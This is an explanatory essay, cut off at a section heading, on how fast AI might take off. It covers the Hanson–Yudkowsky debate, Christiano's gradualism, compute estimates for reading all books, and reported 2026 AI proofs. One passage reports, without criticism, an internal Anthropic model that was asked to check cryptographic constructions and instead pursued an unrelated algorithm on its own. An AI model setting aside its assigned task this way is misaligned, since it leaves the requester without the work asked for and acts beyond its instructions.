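Robin Hanson expects AI to improve the way cars and aeroplanes did, through thousands of modest changes by many people in many places. Each change would help only a little, so no project could use one to get far ahead of the rest of the world. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

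### Why powerful insights might be rare

One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By 1962, Engelbart had realized that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and then use those to build still better ones. The team followed this plan for years without becoming extraordinarily productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the team's output improved its own abilities too slowly.

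In 2010 Hanson made the same point about cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities and use it to design a city that makes all the others obsolete. Cities improve as people get many details right. Hanson thinks minds are similar, because nobody understands how their parts depend on one another well enough to redesign them all at once. But AI developers, unlike city planners, can train a small model with a new design, see how well it does and throw it away.

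Hanson doubted that even a run of breakthroughs would let one small project take over. He imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights in a row, each of which doubles its system's effectiveness. The total gain would be $2^{20}$, or about a million, which he called nowhere near enough. On the same assumption, Yudkowsky's guess of about ten missing insights gives only $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. But the doubling is Hanson's assumption, and Yudkowsky expected a larger gain from each insight.

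Hanson's main evidence is research on innovation, which finds that most of the value lies in many small innovations and that the rare big ones usually need small ones to work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he used citations to measure how "lumpy" research is, meaning how much of its progress comes in large pieces. Most papers get few citations, the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total, and the pattern is about the same in every field. Similarly, the largest jumps in the speed or efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800 make up a small part of the overall gain.

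Citations are a poor measure of how much an idea improves a machine, since researchers often stop citing a method once everyone uses it. The locomotive record is better evidence because it measures performance directly. But AI, unlike locomotives, could do research to improve itself, so its progress may not follow the same pattern.

Hanson also reported that older AI researchers saw most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. The transformer fits this description, since researchers had been adding attention to other networks for about three years before Google's team built a network mainly out of it. The transformer still made a very large difference, so a rearrangement of old ideas can be a powerful insight.

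### Eurisko, Cyc and the importance of content

Hanson's belief in the importance of content was strongly influenced by Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed before starting Cyc. Eurisko solved problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it could also apply its heuristics to one another. For example, it changed "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". It could also revise the heuristics it used to make revisions. This was recursive self-improvement on a small scale, but after a while Eurisko found no more useful changes to make.

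Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, so he set out to give one, Cyc, a huge stock of knowledge by hand, until it could read and ask questions for itself. In 1993, Lenat and a colleague, R. V. Guha, described Cyc's software as scaffolding for its content. They changed the code only when new content required it.

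Hanson found this plausible, and argued that Yudkowsky, given how much he admired Eurisko, should take its author's lesson seriously. If people overrate architecture, a better architecture is less likely to cause a sudden takeoff. Hanson also noted that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense, so he saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. His test was to replace every English name in a system with a random string of symbols and see what the system could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would keep little beyond counting and simple logic. Hanson objected that a person who heard and spoke only random strings couldn't hold a conversation either, so the test would miss the knowledge that makes conversation possible.

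Hanson defined a system's architecture as its few most important and least modular features, and its content as all the small, modular ones. His content therefore includes a lot of design work, such as specialised pieces of code, as well as facts like the capital of France and the statements that people type into Cyc.

This explains why he expected progress to be slow, since content that people write grows only as fast as they can write it. But Lenat's plan included a point at which the system would start to read and learn unaided, and from then on human labour would no longer limit how fast the content grew.

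### Whether one system can use what another has learned

If AI systems can easily use one another's knowledge and improvements, a firm gains more by trading than by working alone, and growth spreads through the economy. If they can't, the gains from a system's self-improvement stay with that system, and one project can get far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky argued that AIs would have trouble sharing what they learned. In 2008, a programmer writing a new AI could get databases of raw examples but could not buy knowledge that another program had already learned. The designs researchers presented at AI conferences differed so much that even creating a common language for facts would have taken immense work. He thought even two copies of the same program would have trouble if each formed its own concept of an apple and built further ideas on it, because their thoughts would in effect be in different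 languages. He expected sharing to become harder at first as AIs grew more sophisticated. Code improvements would also be hard to share, because an AI could change its own program far more easily than it could adapt the change for an AI with a different design.

Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start in a confusing variety of forms, as when early cars included steam-powered ones, and then converge. Once commercial developers find out what works, most adopt it and compete on small variations. He thought loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share standards. Shared standards also make leaks more useful, since a firm can more easily copy a rival whose design resembles its own.

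Hanson went further and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby was an example of that. Hanson answered that a baby's genes already encode a lot about which patterns to look for, and that its parents direct its attention and tell it many things. He argued that any AI would likewise have to inherit large parts of what humanity had built up. Language models have since partly supported both positions. They learn from raw text with very little built in, which is close to what Hanson dismissed, but that text contains an enormous amount of knowledge that people had accumulated.

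### Christiano's argument that a worse version comes first

Christiano expects gradual progress because many people try to build any valuable technology, and somebody usually produces a worse version before anyone produces a good one. The worse version is already useful, so it changes the world somewhat before the good version changes it a lot. He applies this to recursive self-improvement too, and expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. His argument doesn't rely on Cyc or on a market of specialised firms.

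He attributes the gap between chimpanzees and humans to what evolution selected for. Chimpanzees did not evolve under strong pressure to be good at science or technology, so a fairly small change in the brain could bring a large gain in those abilities. AI companies work hard to make AI useful, so they are less likely to have overlooked a gain of that size.

Nuclear weapons are an exception to this pattern. The first atomic bombs released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than ordinary explosives. An explosive chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so nobody could improve ordinary bombs gradually by adding a little nuclear material at a time. Christiano's argument fails if general intelligence has a similar threshold, as Yudkowsky and Byrnes suspect.

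Go is harder to classify. In 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs, at about fourth or fifth dan. DeepMind estimated that the first version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, was four or five stones stronger, where a stone is one extra move that a weaker player gets as a handicap. Extra computation during play explained about one of those stones. A gain of roughly a stone a year looks gradual, but a much stronger version followed within months. Go programs also had little commercial value, so on Christiano's view a jump was more likely there than in a field where many companies were already competing.

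### Gradual progress can still be quick

Hanson links small steps to an arrival that people can see coming. Suppose AI needs a single lucky discovery that takes 200 years on average. The chance is then one in 200 every year, including next year. If AI needs many discoveries, the luck averages out, and he suggested that it might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected. The statistics support him. If $N$ discoveries must follow one another, and each takes a random, independent time with an average of $\mu/N$ years, the total time averages $\mu$ years. For the usual model of random waiting times, its standard deviation is

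$$\sigma = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With $\mu = 200$, that means 200 years for one discovery but only 20 years for a hundred.

This calculation doesn't determine how large $\mu$ is. A thousand improvements take about nineteen years at one a week, but a hundred days at ten a day. Progress in small pieces would make a takeoff smooth, but the takeoff would be slow only if improvements kept arriving at roughly the human pace. Many AIs doing research in parallel might produce small improvements very quickly.

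Hanson expects a moderate pace because he thinks innovations come from the variety of people who build and use a thing. A laboratory full of AI researchers would lack the users. This argument is plausible for software that has to work in hospitals or on building sites, but less so for cheaper training or better performance in mathematics, where developers can measure the effect of a change themselves.

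In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. That looks far too late compared with the 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues. He can be wrong about the date and still be right that progress comes in small pieces, but his error shows how little we can infer about speed from that claim.

### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which, like AlphaZero, learned without human games. It became superhuman after three days. It used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, while earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each task.

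Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and DeepMind got a stronger program by discarding all of it. As he understood Hanson, such stores of knowledge were supposed to prevent rapid gains across many fields. Hanson had also expected developers to depend on components from a large market of suppliers, but one laboratory had built this simple system. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. This happened without recursive self-improvement, so Yudkowsky concluded that very fast gains don't require it.

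Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that people could practise too, and they still took centuries. To rule out a fast takeoff, Hanson would have to assume that the wider world contains facts that even an extremely fast learner couldn't pick up quickly. Yudkowsky wanted people to write that assumption down and look for evidence against it, because so much would depend on it.

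Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple tools could be superhuman at narrow tasks. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted lines to data better than any person. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool, which he considered little evidence on whether a few tools could ever do most of the work in an economy. Programmers already have many simple, powerful tools, yet they solve most problems with complicated combinations of them. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems with broad abilities, arguably including the human brain.

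In an interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, meaning a large single advance, but said it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He compared the excitement about it to the belief in the 1960s that a machine able to play chess could do anything. He thinks intelligence consists of many tools, most of them not fully general. He doubted that researchers could reproduce even an insect's ability to handle a range of small, messy problems.

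One commenter who found Hanson more convincing said that a single program couldn't settle much, but that a long series of AI systems that became more capable without becoming more complex would support Yudkowsky's view. Something close to this has happened. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 beat many specialised programs using a simple, off-the-shelf transformer and a lot of compute. These models support Yudkowsky's view that a simple design can do many things, but not his low opinion of human knowledge, since they learned almost everything from human writing, unlike AlphaGo Zero.

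### Hanson's position since large language models

In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) acknowledged that fairly simple architectures trained on very large datasets performed well on an impressively wide range of tasks. He still thought too many people treated a sudden takeoff by one system as the default scenario.

In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) expects that if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition lasting about a decade at some point in the next few centuries. After it, output would double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years today. An even faster period might follow within a year or two. To overtake the whole world instead, one venture would have to keep its key innovation from everyone else, coordinate its own enormous operations, and be an agent with its own goals and plans rather than a tool.

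He bases this on the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the three occasions when growth sped up most. Each may have depended on one underlying innovation, but large parts of the relevant world then grew together. Three cases make a very small sample, and the arrival of humans fits his argument poorly, since chimpanzees got no share of the growth that followed. In the earlier debate, Hanson answered that each new transition has spread its gains more evenly than the one before, because people have become better at copying one another. AI might continue this trend, or it might leave humans with no share of the growth, as happened to chimpanzees.

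Hanson also considered whether a model that predicts the next token might reach human performance with enough data and hardware. Even if it did, he wrote, it couldn't begin a runaway takeoff unless it was also very good at designing and testing new architectures. AI is much closer to this in 2026, writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. In *AI Architecture*, Hanson judged large language models about as impressive, for their time, as the best new systems of each earlier decade. That judgment is hard to defend now, because no earlier generation of AI could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

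### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a LessWrong user reread the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and scored the predictions that had strong evidence for or against them fifteen years later. For each one, the reviewer asked whether events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky. Hanson came out slightly ahead, though the reviewer thought a reasonable person could call it anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

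| Question | Verdict in 2023 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | No, as Yudkowsky said | Holds |
| Would AI arrive before brain emulations? | Probably, as Yudkowsky said | Holds more strongly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | Yes, as Hanson said | Holds in part |
| Do better algorithms spread between projects? | Yes, as Hanson said | Mostly holds |
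| Does powerful AI need a lot of compute? | Yes, as Hanson said | Holds for the leading systems so far |
| Do a few insights and a simple design suffice? | Depends on what each man meant | Still unsettled |
| Does AI need human knowledge? | Unsettled, leaning to Hanson if language models matter most | Leans further to Hanson as a starting point |

Cyc's owners reported about 25 million statements by 2023, but language models surpassed it at almost everything. Hanson had already acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. One commenter thought Cyc should count more heavily against Hanson, since his reasons for admiring it implied that deep learning shouldn't have worked at all.

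On sharing, the reviewer pointed out that most developers had converged on the transformer, routinely reused parts of trained networks, and could merge some image models by averaging their weights. Commenters answered that averaging requires a common starting point and similar early training, so two separately trained language models can't pool their knowledge this way. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had won, because developers mostly trained new systems from scratch. Knowledge does pass easily between models through text, as when hobbyists trained small models on GPT-4's answers. The situation is roughly the same in 2026. Sharing is as common as Hanson expected, but Yudkowsky's apple example was also sound, because the weights of separately trained networks don't correspond.

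Algorithms have spread more easily than he expected. An improvement to the transformer can help with text, speech and images. The leading companies publish less than they did in 2017, but none has kept its rivals far behind for long.

The reviewer's main example on compute was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom. Running it on graphics chips let its developers make it much larger. One commenter replied that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the transformer paper than from modern chips. Another noted that a trained language model could run on a laptop. But a small model with fixed weights on a 2023 laptop falls far short of the human-level mind that Yudkowsky had imagined running on a 2008 desktop. Hanson was right about how developers would build powerful AI.

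The argument over insights was partly about what Yudkowsky and Hanson had predicted. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued. He also said he had told Hanson that humans have no special brain area for designing cars, but the reviewer couldn't find this remark in the debate. Yudkowsky accepted that scaling made it more plausible for AI to spend time somewhat above human level without becoming superintelligent, which moves him a little towards a slower takeoff.

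A simple design is also different from a small number of insights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to many little changes, which sounds like Hanson's view. A commenter replied that more compute explained most of the improvement, and expected someone to match GPT-4's performance and efficiency within two or three years using very simple code and at most two new insights. The prediction was about half right. In 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 reached roughly GPT-4's level with a nearly standard transformer, but it probably used more training compute. DeepSeek's V3 reached that level with far less compute later that year, but by combining several changes to the design and the training method.

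The reviewer was least sure about human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned without it, but DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II began by imitating human players. The reviewer wrongly said the same of OpenAI's program for Dota 2, which learned by playing against itself from random weights, although engineers wrote some of its behaviour by hand. Language models were stronger evidence, since they were by far the most general AI systems and learned from a large share of everything people had written.

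Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, but they still start with a model trained on human writing, so Hanson was right that AI would need a vast stock of content. His best reason for thinking this stock would grow slowly was that he expected people to build much of it by hand, but language models acquired it in training runs of a few months.

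## The case that learning from existing knowledge brings a fast takeoff

If a few months of training can teach a system a large share of what people have written, learned content might itself be a reason to expect a fast takeoff. A chemist can follow only a small part of chemistry, but a capable enough AI could read all of chemistry, engineering, law and medicine, and might notice connections between fields whose specialists never read each other's work.

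Copying strengthens the case because what one model learns doesn't have to be learned again. Every new surgeon has to learn an operation from the beginning, but once developers have trained a model, they can copy its weights, and everything it learned, to any number of machines. The takeoff would be fast if the system had roughly human ability when it started reading and far greater ability when it finished.

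### How long it would take to read everything

Byrnes's fast case has an AI absorb about 50 million books in a day. If each has 100,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 38,000 years. English text comes to roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so the books contain

$$5\times10^{7}\times10^{5}\times1.3 = 6.5\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}.$$

Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the prediction, and the other four go into working out how to change the weights. Many models use only some of their weights for any given token, so what matters is the number of active weights, $N$. With 100 billion active weights and $D$ tokens, one pass through the books takes

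$$C \approx 6ND = 6\times10^{11}\times6.5\times10^{12} \approx 3.9\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, would finish in about 27 hours. Each chip would be running at about 40% of the maximum speed of the standard data-centre chips of 2025, which a well-run training job can realistically achieve. Byrnes's estimate of 24 hours is therefore about right for the books, and the leading companies already have enough chips.

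The video would take much more computation. A hundred thousand years is about $3.2\times10^{12}$ seconds, so at 250 tokens per second of video, the total is $7.9\times10^{14}$ tokens, about 120 times as many as in the books. The same cluster would need four and a half months, and finishing in a day would take about 14 million chips. The figure of 250 tokens is an assumption, and a system that ignored most of the picture could use far fewer.

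### Why one pass is not deep understanding

Byrnes imagined an AI that could *deeply understand* all this material, but a single training pass does much less. It updates the weights only once for each passage. A physics student works through the problems, goes back when a later chapter seems to contradict an earlier one, and asks what else would follow. A single pass doesn't make a model do any of this.

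In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought OpenAI's GPT-3 might already talk about abstract science better than many people could. Yudkowsky granted that the model had been trained on a wider range of text than any of them had read, but thought it lacked the depth for that breadth to amount to anything. Cannell (2023) argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the largest language models of the time captured only some of human intelligence, even though their training used roughly as much computation as a brain uses in a lifetime and orders of magnitude more data.

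Deeper reading would take more compute. Suppose that for every token it reads, a model writes ten tokens of notes in which it solves exercises and compares one book with another, and that developers then train it on those notes. Writing takes about two operations per active weight per token, so writing notes on the books would take $1.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and training on the notes would take another $3.9\times10^{25}$.

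| Task | FLOP | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through 50 million books | $3.9\times10^{24}$ | 27 hours |
| The same books, with ten tokens of notes per token read, and training on the notes | $5.6\times10^{25}$ | 16 days |
| One pass through 100,000 years of video | $4.7\times10^{26}$ | 4.5 months |

Chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so the 16 days could easily become several months. That would still be a fast takeoff if the reading had the effect Byrnes imagined. The arithmetic does not show whether ten tokens of notes, or a thousand, would give any existing model that kind of understanding.

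### Models have already read most public text

The main objection to this argument is that developers have more or less tested it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020. Four years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, more than twice as many as all books contain, though most of its text came from the web. Language models have now learned from most of the useful public text. Over several years, each generation learned from more of it than the last. Their abilities rose fairly steadily, and no single training run took a model from human ability to far beyond it.

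One answer is that a better reader can learn more from the same text, so the existing stock could still produce a jump if such a reader came along. A commenter in a later debate about human evolution suggested that there is a threshold of understanding above which everything on the internet suddenly becomes far more useful. The commenter imagined giving copies of a 12-year-old a thousand years to study the internet, and doubted that anything useful would come of it. Copies of the same person at 19 might also fail, but the commenter thought they would have some chance of succeeding spectacularly, because they might be mature enough to plan their studies and divide up the work.

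Another commenter agreed that an AI might improve abruptly once it could tell which of its sources were good. But developers use each generation of models to select or write training data for the next, so most of that gain is spread across generations. A sudden jump would therefore require some kind of understanding that slightly weaker models couldn't pass on by choosing better texts.

Byrnes's candidate for the better reader is the new type of AI he expects to replace language models. If a fast takeoff requires such a system, it depends on a discovery about architecture, and learned content only explains why the discovery would have such large effects so soon. Learned content could bring a fast takeoff by itself only if something like today's models gained access to a large new stock of knowledge.

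### What is left to learn

Video is the largest stock of public material that models haven't fully used. It shows many things that people rarely write down, such as how a mechanic loosens a stuck bolt. But each frame is nearly the same as the one before, so 120 times as many tokens contain far less than 120 times as much knowledge.

An AI may learn more per word from private records than from public text. Companies hold emails, designs and source code, and laboratories hold notes on failed experiments that journals seldom publish. But these records have thousands of owners, many of whom don't want to share them. AI developers would probably get access one agreement at a time, so the gains would come gradually.

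The amount of experience a model can get from being used is not fixed. A million copies of a model, each processing 50 tokens a second, would process about 4.3 trillion tokens a day, two thirds as many as the 50 million books contain. Some of this would be new information, such as that a repair failed or a customer rejected a design. At present, models do not retain most of it.

Continual learning would change that, and copies of one model could pool their experience quite easily. If $K$ copies start with the same weights $w$ and each computes its own gradient $g_k$ from what it has just seen, developers can apply the average to all of them:

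$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k.$$

Large training runs already divide their data among many chips in this way. The method works only between copies with matching weights, so separately trained rivals can't use it to share what they know. Yudkowsky had this kind of advantage in mind when he told Ngo that human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas developers could run more and more of an AI. Ngo replied that it was hard to make a trained network better by giving it more computation while it ran. The objection was fair in 2021, but models have since learned to reason at length before answering, and more computation often improves the result.

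It is less clear what the copies should learn from. In 2026, one commenter suggested to Byrnes that a million copies of a model could work for a week, and their experiences could be used to train its successor a month later. The commenter thought this would play the role of human culture, in which each generation teaches the next. Byrnes expected it to help a little at first and then fail, because the model would make mistakes, further training would entrench them in its weights, and it would then make worse ones with more confidence.

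A short calculation shows why raw output isn't enough. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model writes text $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the probability after further training on the model's own writing. The average loss on that writing is

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The second measures how far $q$ differs from $p$ and is zero only when they are the same, so the best the model can do is stay unchanged. If developers sample only its most likely words, repeated training makes it give more and more probability to what it already tended to write.

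Any improvement has to come from information the model didn't already have, such as an experimental result, a user's correction or a program passing a test. Another commenter made this point against Byrnes, arguing that copies doing real work would collect new data and have people review it, and that developers would train on the finished papers and textbooks rather than the rough notes. Byrnes's worry then applies mainly to fields where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one.

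New knowledge is also slower to acquire, because a model can train on a million existing sentences at once but has to write a new one token by token. A commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that current chips therefore speed up learning from existing human knowledge much more than they speed up gathering new experience. The 27-hour figure for the books depends on training in parallel, and no similar figure exists for knowledge that nobody has recorded yet.

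### Does imitation stop at the edge of human knowledge?

Even a model that learned perfectly from text might stop improving once it knew what people know. A model that predicts human text gets a low loss by writing what a person would have written, including the errors. Cannell summarized this as "humans in produces humans out". *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* similarly argues that large models are less like autonomous agents than like earlier cultural technologies, which let people use what others have learned.

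Yudkowsky applied the argument to science in 2021. Ngo asked him to imagine a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether the model would make points it had read online or good ones that no economist had ever made. If it only repeated what it had read, he thought, it would be no closer to doing science, or even to inventing the hand axe.

However, predicting a text can require more knowledge than its writer had. A chemist can record a melting point by reading an instrument, but predicting it requires some knowledge of chemistry. A model can also combine the knowledge of thousands of specialists, none of whom has all of it. So imitation doesn't strictly limit a model to the level of the best human, though it gives the model little practice in discovering things that no text contains.

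Reinforcement learning supplies some of that practice. Suppose a fraction $s$ of a model's answers to a hard problem pass an automatic check, and developers train it only on those. The model then moves towards the distribution

$$p(x \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(x)}{s}\quad\text{for answers that pass},$$

and zero for the rest. Each answer that passes adds $\log_2(1/s)$ bits of information, or about 10 bits if one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The information comes from the checker, so it isn't limited to what people have written. If the model never succeeds, it learns nothing. But success on easier problems raises its chances on slightly harder ones, and training can continue from there.

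Mathematics suits this method unusually well. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formally written proof, so it can reject a wrong one without human judgement. No comparable program can check whether a model's plan for a company is sound. If reinforcement learning can take models past human knowledge in any field, it should do so first in mathematics.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

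The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, and the standard method takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and takes about $n^3$ steps. After decades of work, researchers had sped up these methods by only small factors, and they conjectured that neither exponent could be lowered. *Computational Complexity's 3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My! (2026)*, a post on a computer science blog, reproduces a draft from two years earlier that called these conjectures "widely believed".

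*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures with an algorithm that an internal Anthropic model had found. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The practical gain is negligible, since even for a billion numbers the 3SUM improvement saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. But many other results relied on these conjectures, and the same algorithm speeds up a long list of related problems.

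An Anthropic employee had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Instead, it developed the algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens (about 120 books of text) with no human input. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result.

Nearly all the ideas behind the algorithm already existed. It adapts a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which built on an identity Arnold Schönhage published the year before. The ordinary method computes every entry of the product, while the new one skips operations that affect only unneeded entries. Other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem of this kind, in order to argue that it must be hard. The same conversions mean that a faster algorithm for it also solves the original problems faster.

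Vassilevska Williams had even thought of the central idea. In 2022 and 2023, a doctoral student tried it on several other identities without success and wrote up the attempts, but the notes then went unused. After the discovery, Vassilevska Williams gave the notes to two publicly available Claude models, along with Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating related conjectures. One model refuted those conjectures in 20 minutes and the other in 27, and each needed one more prompt to reach the key algorithm. Without the notes, both models failed in all three attempts.

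There were few trials, and the prompts told the models which old paper to use, but the results still show how much can depend on one unpublished idea. The internal model worked out the approach itself. The public models had Coppersmith's paper but couldn't work out what followed from it until someone supplied the approach, which is good evidence that a model can read a text without understanding its consequences.

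The result lay very close to existing knowledge, as a believer in the imitation ceiling could point out, but that also helps the case for a fast takeoff. Published work evidently contained an important result that the best specialists had missed for decades, and one session was enough to find it. If it contains many more such results, a system that has read everything might find them in quick succession. A model with 100 billion active weights would need about $3\times10^{18}$ FLOP to write 16 million tokens. Even if generation were a hundred times less efficient than training, a cluster of 100,000 chips could run about ten thousand sessions of that length a day. However, the internal model's size isn't public, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many similar sessions found nothing.

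Other results followed within weeks. *Anthropic's A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT (2026)* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the proof, and according to the publication page, humans understand only "some parts" of the text. *Quanta Magazine's AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now? (2026)* reported in October that experts had managed to understand an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

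On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all 175,187 files and checked them with two independent programs, which found no errors. Within five days of the release, other Anthropic staff and Claude rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed.

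This proof needed much more human guidance than the work on 3SUM. Alpöge had planned to attack the problem since he was a student, and he chose the strategy, which derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in a simpler setting. He says Claude then went far ahead of him, using areas of mathematics he hadn't mastered. Torres (2026) collected the first reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. One number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. A journalist contrasted Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

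No human text contained these proofs, so the claim that AI trained on human writing can't go beyond human knowledge is false, at least in mathematics. The models passed Yudkowsky's test by making good points that no professor had made before. But they had also been trained with extensive reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from their success how far imitation alone would have taken them. It could still be true that models go beyond human knowledge only where answers can be checked quickly and reliably. The autumn's results can't test that claim, because they all come from fields where such checks exist.

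They don't settle the dispute about continual learning either. Byrnes doubts that models could build a field over decades without people, and nobody has tested whether they could.

### Human culture as a precedent

People who expect a fast takeoff often cite human history as a precedent. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of the time they took to evolve. Yudkowsky saw this as a hint that a small change in design can have enormous effects, while Hanson attributed it to culture. If Hanson is right, the best historical example of a fast takeoff came from learned content.

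Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimated the possible effect of culture. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, so a species improves mainly through small genetic changes, once per generation. If a human brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. By this estimate, culture alone could explain a sudden rise in human capabilities.

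Pope argues that AI can't repeat this, because its developers never made evolution's mistake. They don't train billions of small models and throw away what each one learned. They put most of their computing power into a single large model, which starts by learning from the accumulated knowledge of humanity. Nor would it help much to recover what earlier models learned. If each new model uses ten times the compute of the one before, all its predecessors together used only

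$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{1000}+\cdots=\frac{1}{9}$$

as much as the newest. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* stresses how limited this conclusion is. Pope claims that human history supports neither side, not that it predicts a slow takeoff. Cannell goes further and says that the transition to culture can happen only once. In his view, a mind that can learn anything expressible in language has no higher level of the same kind to reach.

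One critic of Pope's account of evolution argued that culture can't have been a free gain that evolution had overlooked, because animals also pass on what they have acquired, by teaching their young or leaving them a beaver dam. A defender answered that these channels carry a roughly fixed amount of information and give each generation the same head start, whereas human culture carries more over time. The critic replied that other animals also teach and learn, yet only humans took off. Some archaeologists think that cumulative culture itself developed gradually from many social and mental changes, in which case the human rise had no single trigger that AI could repeat or miss.

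Ngo had already made Pope's central point to Yudkowsky in 2021. He had once found the human example fairly convincing, but changed his mind when he realised it depended on a cultural shift that wouldn't recur in AI training. Yudkowsky answered that AI's history would probably contain thresholds of its own, and that people imagine a smooth path only because they don't yet know the details. Ngo thought people would smooth out most of these thresholds by doing whatever AI still couldn't. Early humans had no such help, and he suggested that they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had taught them its culture.

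Much of this dispute comes from confusing inheriting culture with adding to it. A language model inherits human culture when it trains on human writing, and Pope is right that developers have already made that gain. But humans advanced because each generation also added to what it inherited. AI systems have only begun to do this, and mostly with human help. Before the Riemann proof, for example, Alpöge recognised a simpler relative of Stepanov's method in an argument OpenAI had released, so a result from one company's AI helped him direct another company's AI. If a new generation of models takes six months, forty will pass in one human generation, and continual learning would shorten the cycle further.

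Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen this way, either through AI that contributes to AI research or through AI that seeks out its own new training data, for instance by running a rapid cycle of biological experiments and learning from the results. He expects either to produce a smaller jump than culture did for humans, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the previous one. That is a reasonable guess, but a takeoff could be much less dramatic than the rise of humanity and still take less than two years. The pace would also vary between fields, because Lean can check a step of a proof in seconds, while a drug trial takes years.

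## The case that limits on compute and data bring a slow takeoff

Even an AI that learns everything for itself might surpass human ability slowly. In Byrnes's slow version of the learned-content case, the largest supercomputers can barely run the learning algorithm, which gets slower as it learns. Language models already show a milder form of this, because each comparable improvement takes far more computation and text than the last. If that continued past human level, takeoff speed would depend on how quickly people could build chips and power plants and collect new data.

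### How the cost of learning grows

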